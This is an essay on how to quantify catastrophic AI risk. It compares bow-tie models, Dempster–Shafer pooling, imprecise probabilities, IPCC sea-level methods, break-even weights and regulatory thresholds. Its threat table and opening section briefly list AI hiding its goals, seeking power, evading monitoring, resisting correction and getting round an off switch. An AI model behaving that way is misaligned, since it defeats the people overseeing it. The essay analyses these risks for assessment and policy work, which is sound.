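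Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control over AI as well, but most of what it relies on is missing there. The method's third step is to estimate the risk without AI, which is zero by definition, so multiplying it cannot give a useful estimate. There are also no yearly totals of attackers, attempts or losses. Developers could record how often their agents evade monitoring or resist correction, and use that as a starting frequency for the first steps of a scenario. There would still be no record for the later steps, from an escaped system to a disaster that people cannot reverse. Estimates for those steps would rest on judgment, as Carlsmith's did, though with more experts and better questions.

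### What simulation adds to guesses

A *bow-tie* diagram puts a feared event in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. Analysts add barriers on the left that stop a cause from leading to the event, and barriers on the right that limit the harm afterwards. A bow-tie estimate from June 2026 put the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. It lists six threats, and the table shows the most likely values for each.

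| Threat | Chance that it arises | Chance that every barrier fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself very quickly | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI hides its real goals | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| People can no longer correct AI's goals | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI gets round the off switch | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People use AI as a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
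| Total | | | 12.4% |

The total comes from a few multiplications and one sum. The analysts instead gave each input a low, a most likely and a high value and ran a thousand simulations. Their median of 12.8% is slightly higher than the total because some ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it. Using the average of each range gives 12.9% without any simulation.

The narrow range that the simulation adds is misleading because the computer drew every input separately, so high draws for some barriers largely cancelled low draws for others. But the inputs are guesses about related matters, and someone who is too optimistic about one safeguard is probably too optimistic about the rest. The total is 4% if every input takes its low value and 30% if every input takes its high value. The simulation even drew separate values for the same safeguard, such as techniques for aligning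 very capable systems, each time it appeared against a different threat.

The inputs come from published opinions, including Carlsmith's figures and surveys of AI researchers. In several notes, the analysts admit that they inferred a number the source does not contain. They are somewhat reassured that their result agrees with other expert estimates, but a calculation that starts from those estimates could hardly produce a very different result.

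The other half of the diagram has an arithmetical problem. The analysts report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if humans lose control, and conclude that safeguards would prevent most of the harm. But their formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Removing that factor gives about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can occur together. The result therefore does not support their conclusion. Writing the steps down did make it possible to find the mistake, which a single number from an expert would have hidden.

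### Writing the scenarios and pricing them separately

All these models depend on somebody having already thought of the right scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic AI risk is completing the list of possible events, since people tend to imagine nothing much worse than the worst they have seen. It proposes dividing the work between two groups. The first writes detailed accounts of catastrophes, including what causes them and what might have stopped them. The second, made up of insurance underwriters, gives each account a probability and a cost. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats.

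Underwriters are used to pricing events with few records, and they ask practical questions about who would suffer the loss and what would limit it. An underwriter who gives a scenario a probability of 0.2% a year and a cost of $50 billion puts its expected cost at $100 million a year, which can be compared with the price of a safeguard. The paper also recommends keeping the two groups independent, which makes sense because people who have spent weeks on a scenario may find it hard to call it unlikely.

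Detail in a scenario helps an underwriter estimate its cost but can distort the estimate of its probability. Each added detail makes the scenario less likely to come true exactly as written, but may also make it easier to imagine and so seem more likely. Underwriters would do better to estimate the probability of a broad class of events, such as any AI-assisted attack that shuts down a national power grid for a week, and use the detailed scenario to estimate the damage. They would also find it harder than usual to learn from pricing mistakes. An insurer that misjudges storms loses money within a few years and adjusts, but one that misjudges an unprecedented catastrophe may collect premiums for decades before anyone can tell.

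## Methods that avoid a single set of weights

A weight of 0.5 on model B may come from years of comparing two good theories or from having no idea, and the mean estimate is the same either way. Some analysts therefore prefer not to choose a single set of weights when ignorance is the main source of uncertainty.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the problem with a die. Someone has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. If the unseen sides are like the seen ones, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. If each unseen side is as likely as not to have a star, the chance is 5/12. There is no reason to prefer either assumption, and all the person knows is that between one and four sides have a star. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the risk from AI depends mostly on unknowns like the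 unseen sides, and that a single probability hides this.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn's alternative comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. An expert divides 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For a star on the die, the shares are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. *Belief* is the first share, the evidence that supports the outcome. *Plausibility* is the first share plus the third, which is everything that does not count against the outcome. For the star, belief is 17% and plausibility is 67%.

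Experts can also give weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) describes an expert who gives one component a 0.3 chance of having caused a failure and knows nothing about the other two possible causes. A conventional analysis might give those two 0.35 each. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the expert can assign 0.7 to the pair, so each has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.7. An expert on AI could likewise put 0.7 on "misalignment or malfunction" and avoid the equal split that people tend to fall back on when they know little.

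The sceptical and concerned groups of 2023, whose median estimates were about 0.1% and 25%, might agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. Lohn gives the sceptics a hypothetical triplet of 0.05% for a catastrophe, 49.95% against and 50% ignorance, and gives the concerned group 0.05%, 0.15% and 99.8%. Lohn then leaves out the ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which gives 0.1% and 25%. On this reading, the groups disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they know. But splitting the ignorance evenly would turn the same triplets into about 25% and 50%, so the conversion involves an assumption much like the ones about the die. Nobody asked the two groups for triplets, and it is impossible to work them out from the groups' probabilities alone.

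Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. These questions are easy to ask and could show where two experts differ, but combining the answers is much harder.

### Combining two experts

Suppose two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and neither admits any ignorance. Their triplets are 15%, 85%, 0% and 20%, 80%, 0%. Multiplying the matching entries gives 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 29% is conflict, which comes from multiplying each expert's figure for catastrophe by the other's figure for no catastrophe.

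*Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so the belief in catastrophe is 3/71, or 4.2%. Because no ignorance is left, the plausibility is also 4.2%. *Yager's rule*, which Ron Yager proposed in the 1980s, counts the conflict as ignorance, so the belief is 3% and the plausibility is 3% + 29%, or 32%. An ordinary average gives 17.5%.

Dempster's rule gives a figure below both experts' because it treats their opinions as independent pieces of evidence against catastrophe. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, analyse the same calculation, which they call simple multiplicative pooling. They find it appropriate when each person's information is private and the group has no shared background information, so that everyone starts from equal probabilities, here 50%. From that starting point, an estimate of 20% is evidence against a catastrophe. If everyone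 had instead started from 10%, both experts would have found reasons to raise their estimates, and combining those reasons would give 28%.

Whether the experts' evidence is independent matters more as the panel grows. If ten experts all say 20%, Dempster's rule combines their estimates into about one in a million. That might be reasonable if each had made a separate discovery, but absurd if all ten had read the same report. Experts on AI catastrophe are closer to the second case. For people who interpret shared evidence differently, Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*, which takes geometric averages of the entries in the triplets and rescales them.

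The table shows Lohn's results for the same two experts. In the last three rows, the analyst considers each expert 30% reliable and moves 70% of each triplet to ignorance.

| What the experts' other 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| No catastrophe, 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
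| No catastrophe, 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| No catastrophe, 30% reliable | Logarithmic | 5.2% | 75% |

Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. The belief ranges from 3% to 32% from the same expert answers, so the analyst's choices affect the result more than the difference between the experts does.

Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist, showed how badly Dempster's rule can go wrong. In the version that Sentz and Ferson give, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that neither doctor rules out, so Dempster's rule, which discards the conflict between them, gives it a belief of 100%. Yager's rule gives the tumour 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to ignorance, which is more sensible but little help in diagnosing the patient.

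The problem arises partly because each doctor gives zero probability to the other's favoured diagnosis. If each moves one percentage point from their favoured diagnosis to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and the tumour 1.5%. A defender of the rule can fairly say that the doctors should never have ruled anything out completely, but a rule that drops the tumour from 100% to 1.5% after such a small change is a poor choice for experts who answer in round numbers.

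Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling to averaging partly because it has *external Bayesianity*, but says this means analysts can combine the experts in any order. Dietrich and List define the term to mean that updating on shared evidence before or after pooling gives the same answer, as it did with geometric averages of odds. Dempster's rule lacks this property. If new evidence is four times as likely when a catastrophe is coming, updating the pooled 4.2% gives 15%. If both experts update first, the rule gives 41%, because it counts the same evidence twice. The order in which analysts combine experts can matter in logarithmic pooling. If they pool two experts equally and then pool the result equally with a third, the third expert gets half the weight.

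### Keeping a range of weights

A simpler way to admit ignorance is to keep every set of weights the evidence allows and report the range of results. Philosophers call this *imprecise probability*. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of ways to combine people's opinions, treats it as an alternative to averaging.

In the earlier example, three experts gave model B weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The risk per decade is 0.1% under model A, 10% under model B and 50% under the once-overlooked model C. The range of mean estimates widens quickly as the analyst allows for more kinds of ignorance.

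| Weights allowed | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|
| B exactly 0.3, the rest on A | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| B from 0.1 to 0.6, the rest on A | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| The same, after giving C up to 0.1 | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| The same, after giving an unlisted scenario of any risk up to 0.05 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| Any weights on A, B and C | 0.1% | 50% |

New evidence may not narrow the range. Suppose a near miss occurs that is four times as likely under B as under A. By Bayes' rule, B's lowest weight rises from 0.1 to 0.31 and its highest from 0.6 to 0.86, so the range becomes slightly wider. If the analyst starts by allowing every weight from 0 to 1, no such evidence can narrow the range. The analyst has to exclude the extreme weights at the start, which takes the kind of judgment the method was supposed to avoid.

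The usual objection is that a wide range cannot guide a choice. If a safeguard is worth buying only when the risk exceeds 4%, a range of 1.1% to 6.0% does not show whether to buy it. Decision-makers could act on the highest figure, but then anyone could change the policy by adding a model that gives a higher one. They could instead reject only the options that are worse than another option under every allowed set of weights, but this often leaves several to choose from.

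### How sea-level scientists present rival models

Coastal planners have had to work with ranges like these for years, because scientists disagree about how quickly the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will shrink. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, questioned 22 experts at two workshops in 2018. For each ice sheet, the experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for snow accumulation, melting and the flow of ice into the sea, assuming warming of either 2°C or 5°C by 2100.

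Bamber and colleagues weighted the experts using Cooke's classical model. The cut-off that gave the pool its best score would have left only two experts with any weight, so they chose a lower one that kept eight. With 2°C of warming, the weighted panel's median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 26 centimetres and its 95th percentile was 81. With 5°C, these figures were 51 and 178 centimetres.

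The experts also judged how the processes depend on each other, for example how likely extreme melting is if ice flow is extreme. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. The effect was clearest for the worst outcomes. For 2300 with 5°C of warming, the 95th percentile of the total was 8.2 metres if the three ice sheets were treated as independent and 9.7 metres with the links included.

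This elicitation produced one distribution for each amount of warming, but other methods produced quite different ones. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* found that even the shape of the curve an analyst draws through experts' ranges can considerably change projections for Antarctica, particularly at the extremes.

For its 2021 report, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) drew a *probability box* instead of averaging its four sets of ice-sheet projections (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023, *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*). The box shows the lowest and highest value that any of the methods gives for each percentile, so it is wide where the methods' values are far apart. Suppose one method puts the 17th and 83rd percentiles of sea-level rise at 0.5 and 0.8 metres, and another puts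 them at 0.6 and 1.5. The box then runs from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, and both methods give the rise at least a 66% chance of falling inside it.

The IPCC drew two boxes. It had medium confidence in the first, which used two projects that each combined many ice-sheet models. It had low confidence in the second, which added the expert elicitation and a single model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. For 2300 with very high emissions, the cliff model gave a sea-level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, while the other methods gave 1.7 to 6.3 metres. An average could have fallen between 6.3 and 9.5 metres, outside the likely range of every method.

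The summary for policymakers included a dashed curve for a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" in which the ice sheets become unstable, so that readers would not overlook this possibility. The curve follows the upper 83rd percentile of the low-confidence box for very high emissions. It reaches 1.61 metres by 2100, according to *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene*. The label is unfortunate because the IPCC defines "low-likelihood" to include outcomes whose probability is not well known, but many readers will take it to mean improbable.

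Earlier reports show why the presentation matters. In 2007 the IPCC declined to give a likely range and left rapid changes in ice flow out of its totals. Kopp and colleagues think this may have led some users to plan with the incomplete figures alone. In 2013 the IPCC gave a likely range, meaning a probability of about two-thirds, and warned that a collapse in Antarctica could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues checked five regional assessments that used those figures and were prepared without the help of an IPCC author. Four treated the range as having a 90% probability, and only one cited the warning as its reason for considering a higher rise. The 2021 report therefore put the low-confidence figures in the main tables, but nobody yet knows whether that works better.

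Planners can use these ranges by matching them to what is at stake. California's 2018 guidance recommended the 83rd percentile for projects that could tolerate some risk and an extreme scenario for those that could tolerate almost none. Planners can also build a low sea wall on foundations that will support a higher one, then use tide gauge readings to decide whether to raise it. An AI catastrophe is a yes-or-no event, so a probability box for it reduces to a range of probabilities, and there may be no gradual change to monitor. AI risk assessments could easily adopt the practice of showing a poorly understood scenario beside the better-supported estimates, with the reasons for low confidence in it.

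### Starting from the policies

In *robust decision making*, analysts first calculate how each available policy would turn out under every scenario, without weighting the scenarios. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails and try to improve it. They ask what weights would change the choice only after these steps, whereas the usual approach starts with the weights. Kopp and colleagues recommend methods of this kind for cautious decision-makers with a lot at stake when experts cannot agree on probabilities.

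Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a government can spend $20 billion on a safeguard that halves the risk for a decade. The safeguard cuts the expected loss from $1 billion to $0.5 billion if model A is right, and from $100 billion to $50 billion if model B is right. Once its price is included, the safeguard has an expected net cost of $19.5 billion under A and an expected net saving of $30 billion under B.

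If w is B's weight, the two policies cost the same when

30 × w = 19.5 × (1 − w), or w = 19.5/49.5 = 0.39.

This is the *break-even weight*. The government should buy the safeguard if B deserves a weight above 0.39 and decline it if B deserves less. The three experts' weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 fall on both sides of 0.39, so their disagreement affects the decision. If the safeguard cost only $4 billion, the break-even weight would be 0.07. All three experts would then support buying it, and the government would not need to settle on a weight.

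When the experts disagree about the choice, the analysts can look for a better policy. Suppose the government could spend $3 billion on monitoring that would show whether B was right, and buy the $20 billion safeguard only if it was. Because the warning comes late, the safeguard would reduce the risk from 10% to 6% instead of 5%. The table shows the expected cost of each policy in billions of dollars.

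| Policy | If A is right | If B is right | B's weight 0.1 | B's weight 0.4 | B's weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 | 100 | 10.9 | 40.6 | 60.4 |
| Safeguard now | 20.5 | 70 | 25.5 | 40.3 | 50.2 |
| Monitor first | 4 | 83 | 11.9 | 35.6 | 51.4 |

Monitoring is the cheapest policy if B's weight is between 0.15 and 0.56. The experts who gave 0.1 and 0.6 would each prefer a different policy, but by their own estimates monitoring would cost only about $1 billion more, so they could accept it without changing their minds about B. This result depends on the monitoring being reliable, which analysts would have to test.

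Break-even weights also depend on which models are included. In the original choice between buying the $20 billion safeguard and doing nothing, giving model C a weight of just 0.02 would lower B's break-even weight from 0.39 to 0.29, if the safeguard also halved the risk under C. Analysts can see such effects by changing one assumption at a time. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* (2026) introduced an interactive tree of routes to AI catastrophe that lets users do this with their own probabilities. The tree calculates only probabilities, so users would have to add the policies and their costs.

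### Whether every choice implies weights

A Bayesian, who treats all uncertainty as probability, may reply that nobody can avoid weights. A government that buys the $20 billion safeguard is acting as if B's weight were at least 0.39. If it then rejects another safeguard that would be worth buying at any weight above 0.2, the two decisions conflict, and stating a weight would have exposed the mistake. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* adds that putting probabilities on unique events lets people explain their expectations more precisely and stake their reputations on them.

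The reply is right that refusing to state a weight does not make a decision neutral. However, buying the safeguard shows only that the government is acting as if B's weight is between 0.39 and 1. An expert may have some confidence that B deserves more than 0.39 without being able to choose between 0.5 and 0.7, and the decision does not require that choice.

Some choices that seem reasonable would not have the lowest expected cost at any weight. Suppose the monitoring cost $9 billion instead of $3 billion. The government might choose the policy with the smallest maximum *regret*, where regret is the amount by which a policy turns out to cost more than the best one available. The maximum regret would be $30 billion for no safeguard, $19.5 billion for buying it now and $19 billion for monitoring first, so this rule would select monitoring first. At every possible weight on B, however, one of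 the other two policies would have a lower expected cost.

The Bayesian would call that choice an error, and would be right if the government had a weight it trusted. Without one, the government knows that one of the other two policies is cheaper, but not which. The regret rule also has a weakness, because adding a policy that nobody intends to choose can change the regrets and therefore the policy the rule selects. For AI, it therefore seems best to use ranges and break-even weights to find the disagreements that affect a decision, and then ask the experts to argue about those weights.

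## Whether the AI estimates are fit to guide decisions

People can argue usefully about weights only if they can see where the weights came from. Earthquake and volcano studies set a fairly clear standard for this. A good study defines an outcome that can be checked later and lists the routes to it without overlaps or gaps. It publishes the reasons for every weight, separates the people who set the weights from the advocates of each model, and has independent reviewers from start to finish. It also shows how much the result changes when a weight changes, and has a rule for updating the result with new evidence.

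The table shows how well three of the better AI estimates meet this standard: the 2026 expert panel's, Carlsmith's, and those in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which follow Murray and colleagues' method.

| Requirement | 2026 expert panel | Carlsmith's six steps | Cyberattack models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable outcome | Mostly; AI's share of the blame may be unclear | Partly; "permanent" loss of power is hard to confirm | Mostly; yearly losses, though AI's share is hard to isolate |
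| Complete list without overlaps | No list of routes | One route | Selected scenarios |
| Published grounds for weights | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Evaluators separate from advocates | No | No | No |
| Independent review throughout | Not evident | Partly; outsiders reviewed the finished report | Not evident |
| Sensitivity results | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Rule for updating | Repeated surveys, but no rule | No | Yes, for test scores |

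Separating evaluators from advocates would be among the easiest requirements to meet, because it needs no data about catastrophes, but none of the three meets it. Carlsmith, for example, both made the argument and set the probabilities.

The cyberattack models are the most fit to guide decisions, largely because they cover the most ordinary kind of harm. They recalculate expected losses when an AI system gets a new score on either of two hacking tests. They also estimate the losses for a system that gets full marks, but that estimate would stay the same for a still more capable system.

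Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such models. They point out that a model with five uncertain quantities has ten possible correlations between pairs, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Most current models avoid estimating these correlations by assuming that the quantities are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

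They also point out that a model of catastrophe can't be validated without comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to prevent. As a partial substitute, analysts can check whether the same quantities remain the most important when different experts supply the inputs. This would expose an unstable model, but it would not have revealed that the Japanese tsunami logic trees left out a magnitude 9 earthquake.

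### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to such forecasts as research, or to companies using them privately. But they think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models owes the people who lose by it an explanation of why the restriction is needed, which a forecaster's percentage alone does not provide.

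One way to justify a probability is to count similar events, as car insurers do. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they count, which is good enough for setting premiums. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

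A forecaster could also derive the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

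Without a reference class or a theory, people have to trust the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. A forecaster could therefore overstate the probability of every rare danger and still have an excellent record.

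That number is so large partly because only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. A test made up entirely of rare events could be much shorter. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three to happen. If each event's true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will, a result that would have only a 5% probability if the forecaster were right. Organisers could therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating rare dangers. The more serious problem is that they still could not show that someone who is good at judging dam failures is also good at judging extinction from AI.

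Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it. They add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high. This second argument is weaker because, as they acknowledge in a note, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of their range, and the mean is the right number to use in a decision about a single event.

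People who are not used to small probabilities can misread even a sound estimate. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

They would let governments use forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which people can check. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development.

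### Replies to the argument

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that probabilities are clearer than words. People are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy, but percentages would show the difference. He adds that a probability does not have to show how much someone knows, since 50% is the right probability of heads both for a fair coin and for a coin with an unknown bias.

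Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this. They object that these particular numbers lack support, so a defence of probabilities in general does not address their objection. Alexander also claims that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That figure depends on how the person divides up the possibilities, as the experiments on lists showed.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, makes the more damaging point in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who refuse to state probabilities still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. Her example of a useful forecast without a clear reference class is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion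 before 2023 at 34%. The figure rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. This shows that such forecasts can be informative, although the forecasters had news of troop movements and found out within weeks whether they were right.

As with break-even weights, a decision often implies an unstated estimate of the risk. A government that rejects a safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the risk is too low to justify the price. If it adopts only policies that would be worthwhile at a negligible risk, it chooses as if the risk were negligible.

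Narayanan and Kapoor could appeal to their view that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, and it could justify demanding strong evidence before a ban. But it does not lower the risk, and it gives no reason to reject a safeguard that costs money but restricts nobody.

Some people who are very worried about AI also dislike the overall risk figure. A contributor to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* wants forecasters to separate the risk if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques from the risk all things considered. An overall risk of 10% could mean a 20% chance that someone builds such a system and a 50% chance of disaster if they do, or it could mean that someone is certain to build it and the chance of disaster is 10%. A government deciding whether to allow the work needs to know whether the conditional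 risk is 50% or 10%. It should not use the overall figure, because that already includes a guess about what the government will decide.

### How good the methods are

Beard and colleagues informally rated ten types of method for estimating existential risk by how rigorous they were, how well they handled uncertainty, how accessible they were to small research groups, and how useful their results were for policy. Their ratings for six of the methods were as follows.

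| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts by performance or reputation | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
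| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

Weighting the experts did no better overall than simply surveying them. Beard and colleagues explained that nobody can calibrate an expert on unprecedented events, and that success with short-term predictions may not carry over to long-term ones. They recommended structured elicitation for AI in particular, because most estimates at the time came from unstructured surveys. The recent Delphi study of 24 AI risks partly follows that advice.

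Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied in 2020. According to GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum noticed that the methods with the best results were generally the hardest to use. Baum also argued that the size of a risk matters only when it affects a decision, since an action that reduces the risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the risk's size. This is true, but most disputed AI policies do have a downside. Baum's more useful advice is that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis behind a number than from the number itself.

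Beard and colleagues accepted a trade-off between quality and ease of use, but replied in their abstract in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that researchers could easily improve both. For example, they wrote in their original review that many researchers do not explain their reasoning or state their uncertainty, apparently because they fear looking less credible, although doing so would take little effort.

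### Which decisions need an absolute number

To rank risks, an analyst needs only their relative sizes. If every estimate is ten times too high, the order stays the same. The ranking goes wrong only if the errors differ between risks, for example because experts exaggerate the dangers they work on.

Comparing safeguards also requires only the relative sizes of the risks. Suppose one safeguard would halve the risk from misuse and another, at the same price, would remove a fifth of the risk from misalignment. The first is better if the risk from misuse is more than 0.4 times the risk from misalignment. An expert who puts the risk from misuse at 5% and from misalignment at 10% should therefore choose the same safeguard as one who puts them at 0.05% and 0.1%. They may still disagree about whether it is worth its price, because that depends on the absolute risk.

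Jackson and colleagues similarly note that two models may give very different figures for yearly damage but rank three possible safeguards in the same order, which is a good reason to trust the ranking. They add that an estimate covering only some scenarios works as a lower bound. This may be enough for setting priorities, but anyone enforcing a safety limit needs an upper bound.

A numerical limit on risk needs an absolute estimate, and the cyberattack evidence shows how hard that is to obtain. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm from cyberattacks much as Murray and colleagues do, then adjust it for how the developer releases the system. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were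 only $16.6 billion.

If an AI system increased the harm from cybercrime by 1%, the extra damage would be $5 billion on the central estimate, but anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion within the range. A regulator with a limit of $2 billion could not be sure whether the system had crossed it. Uncertainty about the current cost of cybercrime would matter much less for comparing two ways of releasing the system. If publishing its weights would do twice as much extra harm as offering it through a controlled service, that ratio is the same whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical limit.

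Justifying a pause in AI development is harder still, because it requires estimates of the absolute risk, how much a pause would reduce it, and the cost of delay. Suppose a pause would cost $3 trillion in lost growth and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe valued at $1,000 trillion. The pause would be worthwhile if the risk were above 3%. The 2026 panel's medians for 2100 fall on either side of that threshold, at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead examines how high a chance of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth.

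The answer also depends on how much people value human survival, and improving the weights can't resolve disagreement about that. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could put the loss from extinction so high that almost any probability would justify a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward is a reason to believe in God.

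Current estimates can therefore help with ranking and with some comparisons of safeguards, but they cannot show whether a system's risk is above or below a numerical limit when it is close to that limit. They are one consideration among several in deciding whether to pause, and a government that relies on them should publish the range of estimates and explain why it finds one part more convincing.

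### What the rules and companies require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to do risk modelling and risk estimation. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining the term, and experts disagree about what qualifies. That wording does not require developers to put numerical weights on rival scenarios.

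California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with risks of severe harm. Anterola and colleagues give the threshold as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The threshold specifies how large the harm must be but not how probable, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of such harm is acceptable.

Companies' own frameworks mostly set thresholds for what an AI system can do. Anterola and colleagues cite a count of 12 published frameworks, of which nine had such thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" threshold describes abilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which sounds like the result of a calculation but includes no figure. Anthropic had put off setting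 a cyberattack threshold and dropped the category from its framework in February 2026, though it continued to test for the abilities.

Companies' published reports on their systems have the same emphasis. Touzet and colleagues found that public attempts to estimate risk were largely limited to measuring capabilities. They regard a test score as only an input to a risk model, because it does not show who would use the capability or what would stop them.

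None of these rules or frameworks appears to require numerical weights on scenarios. Researchers have recommended more systematic methods for several years. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from other industries and strongly recommended Delphi studies, though they thought fault trees and event trees might be too simple on their own. They also cite a survey in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a system.

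### Who sets the weights

Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers could model the risks, independent experts could audit the models, and regulators could compare the results with a limit set beforehand. Developers know their systems best, but they would also be choosing the scenario weights that determine whether they may sell those systems.

They could get a favourable result without lying. Suppose the limit is a mean risk of 2% per decade and the models are A and B from the earlier examples. With a weight of 0.3 on B, the mean is 3.07% and the system fails. With a weight of 0.1, which one of the three experts in those examples preferred, the mean is 1.1% and the system passes. In a chain of four steps, reducing each probability by a fifth lowers the final estimate by 59%, although each reduction would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

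Competition makes this worse. Anterola and colleagues warn that if one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable threshold, the others come under pressure to do the same. They propose a common minimum, measured in a shared way, that companies could exceed.

Reviewers would need access to test results from unreleased systems. They would also need to be involved before the developer's analysts list the scenarios, because the final calculation doesn't show which scenarios were left out. Someone other than the developer should choose and pay the reviewers, perhaps a regulator funded by a levy on all developers, and the reviewers should be able to withhold approval.

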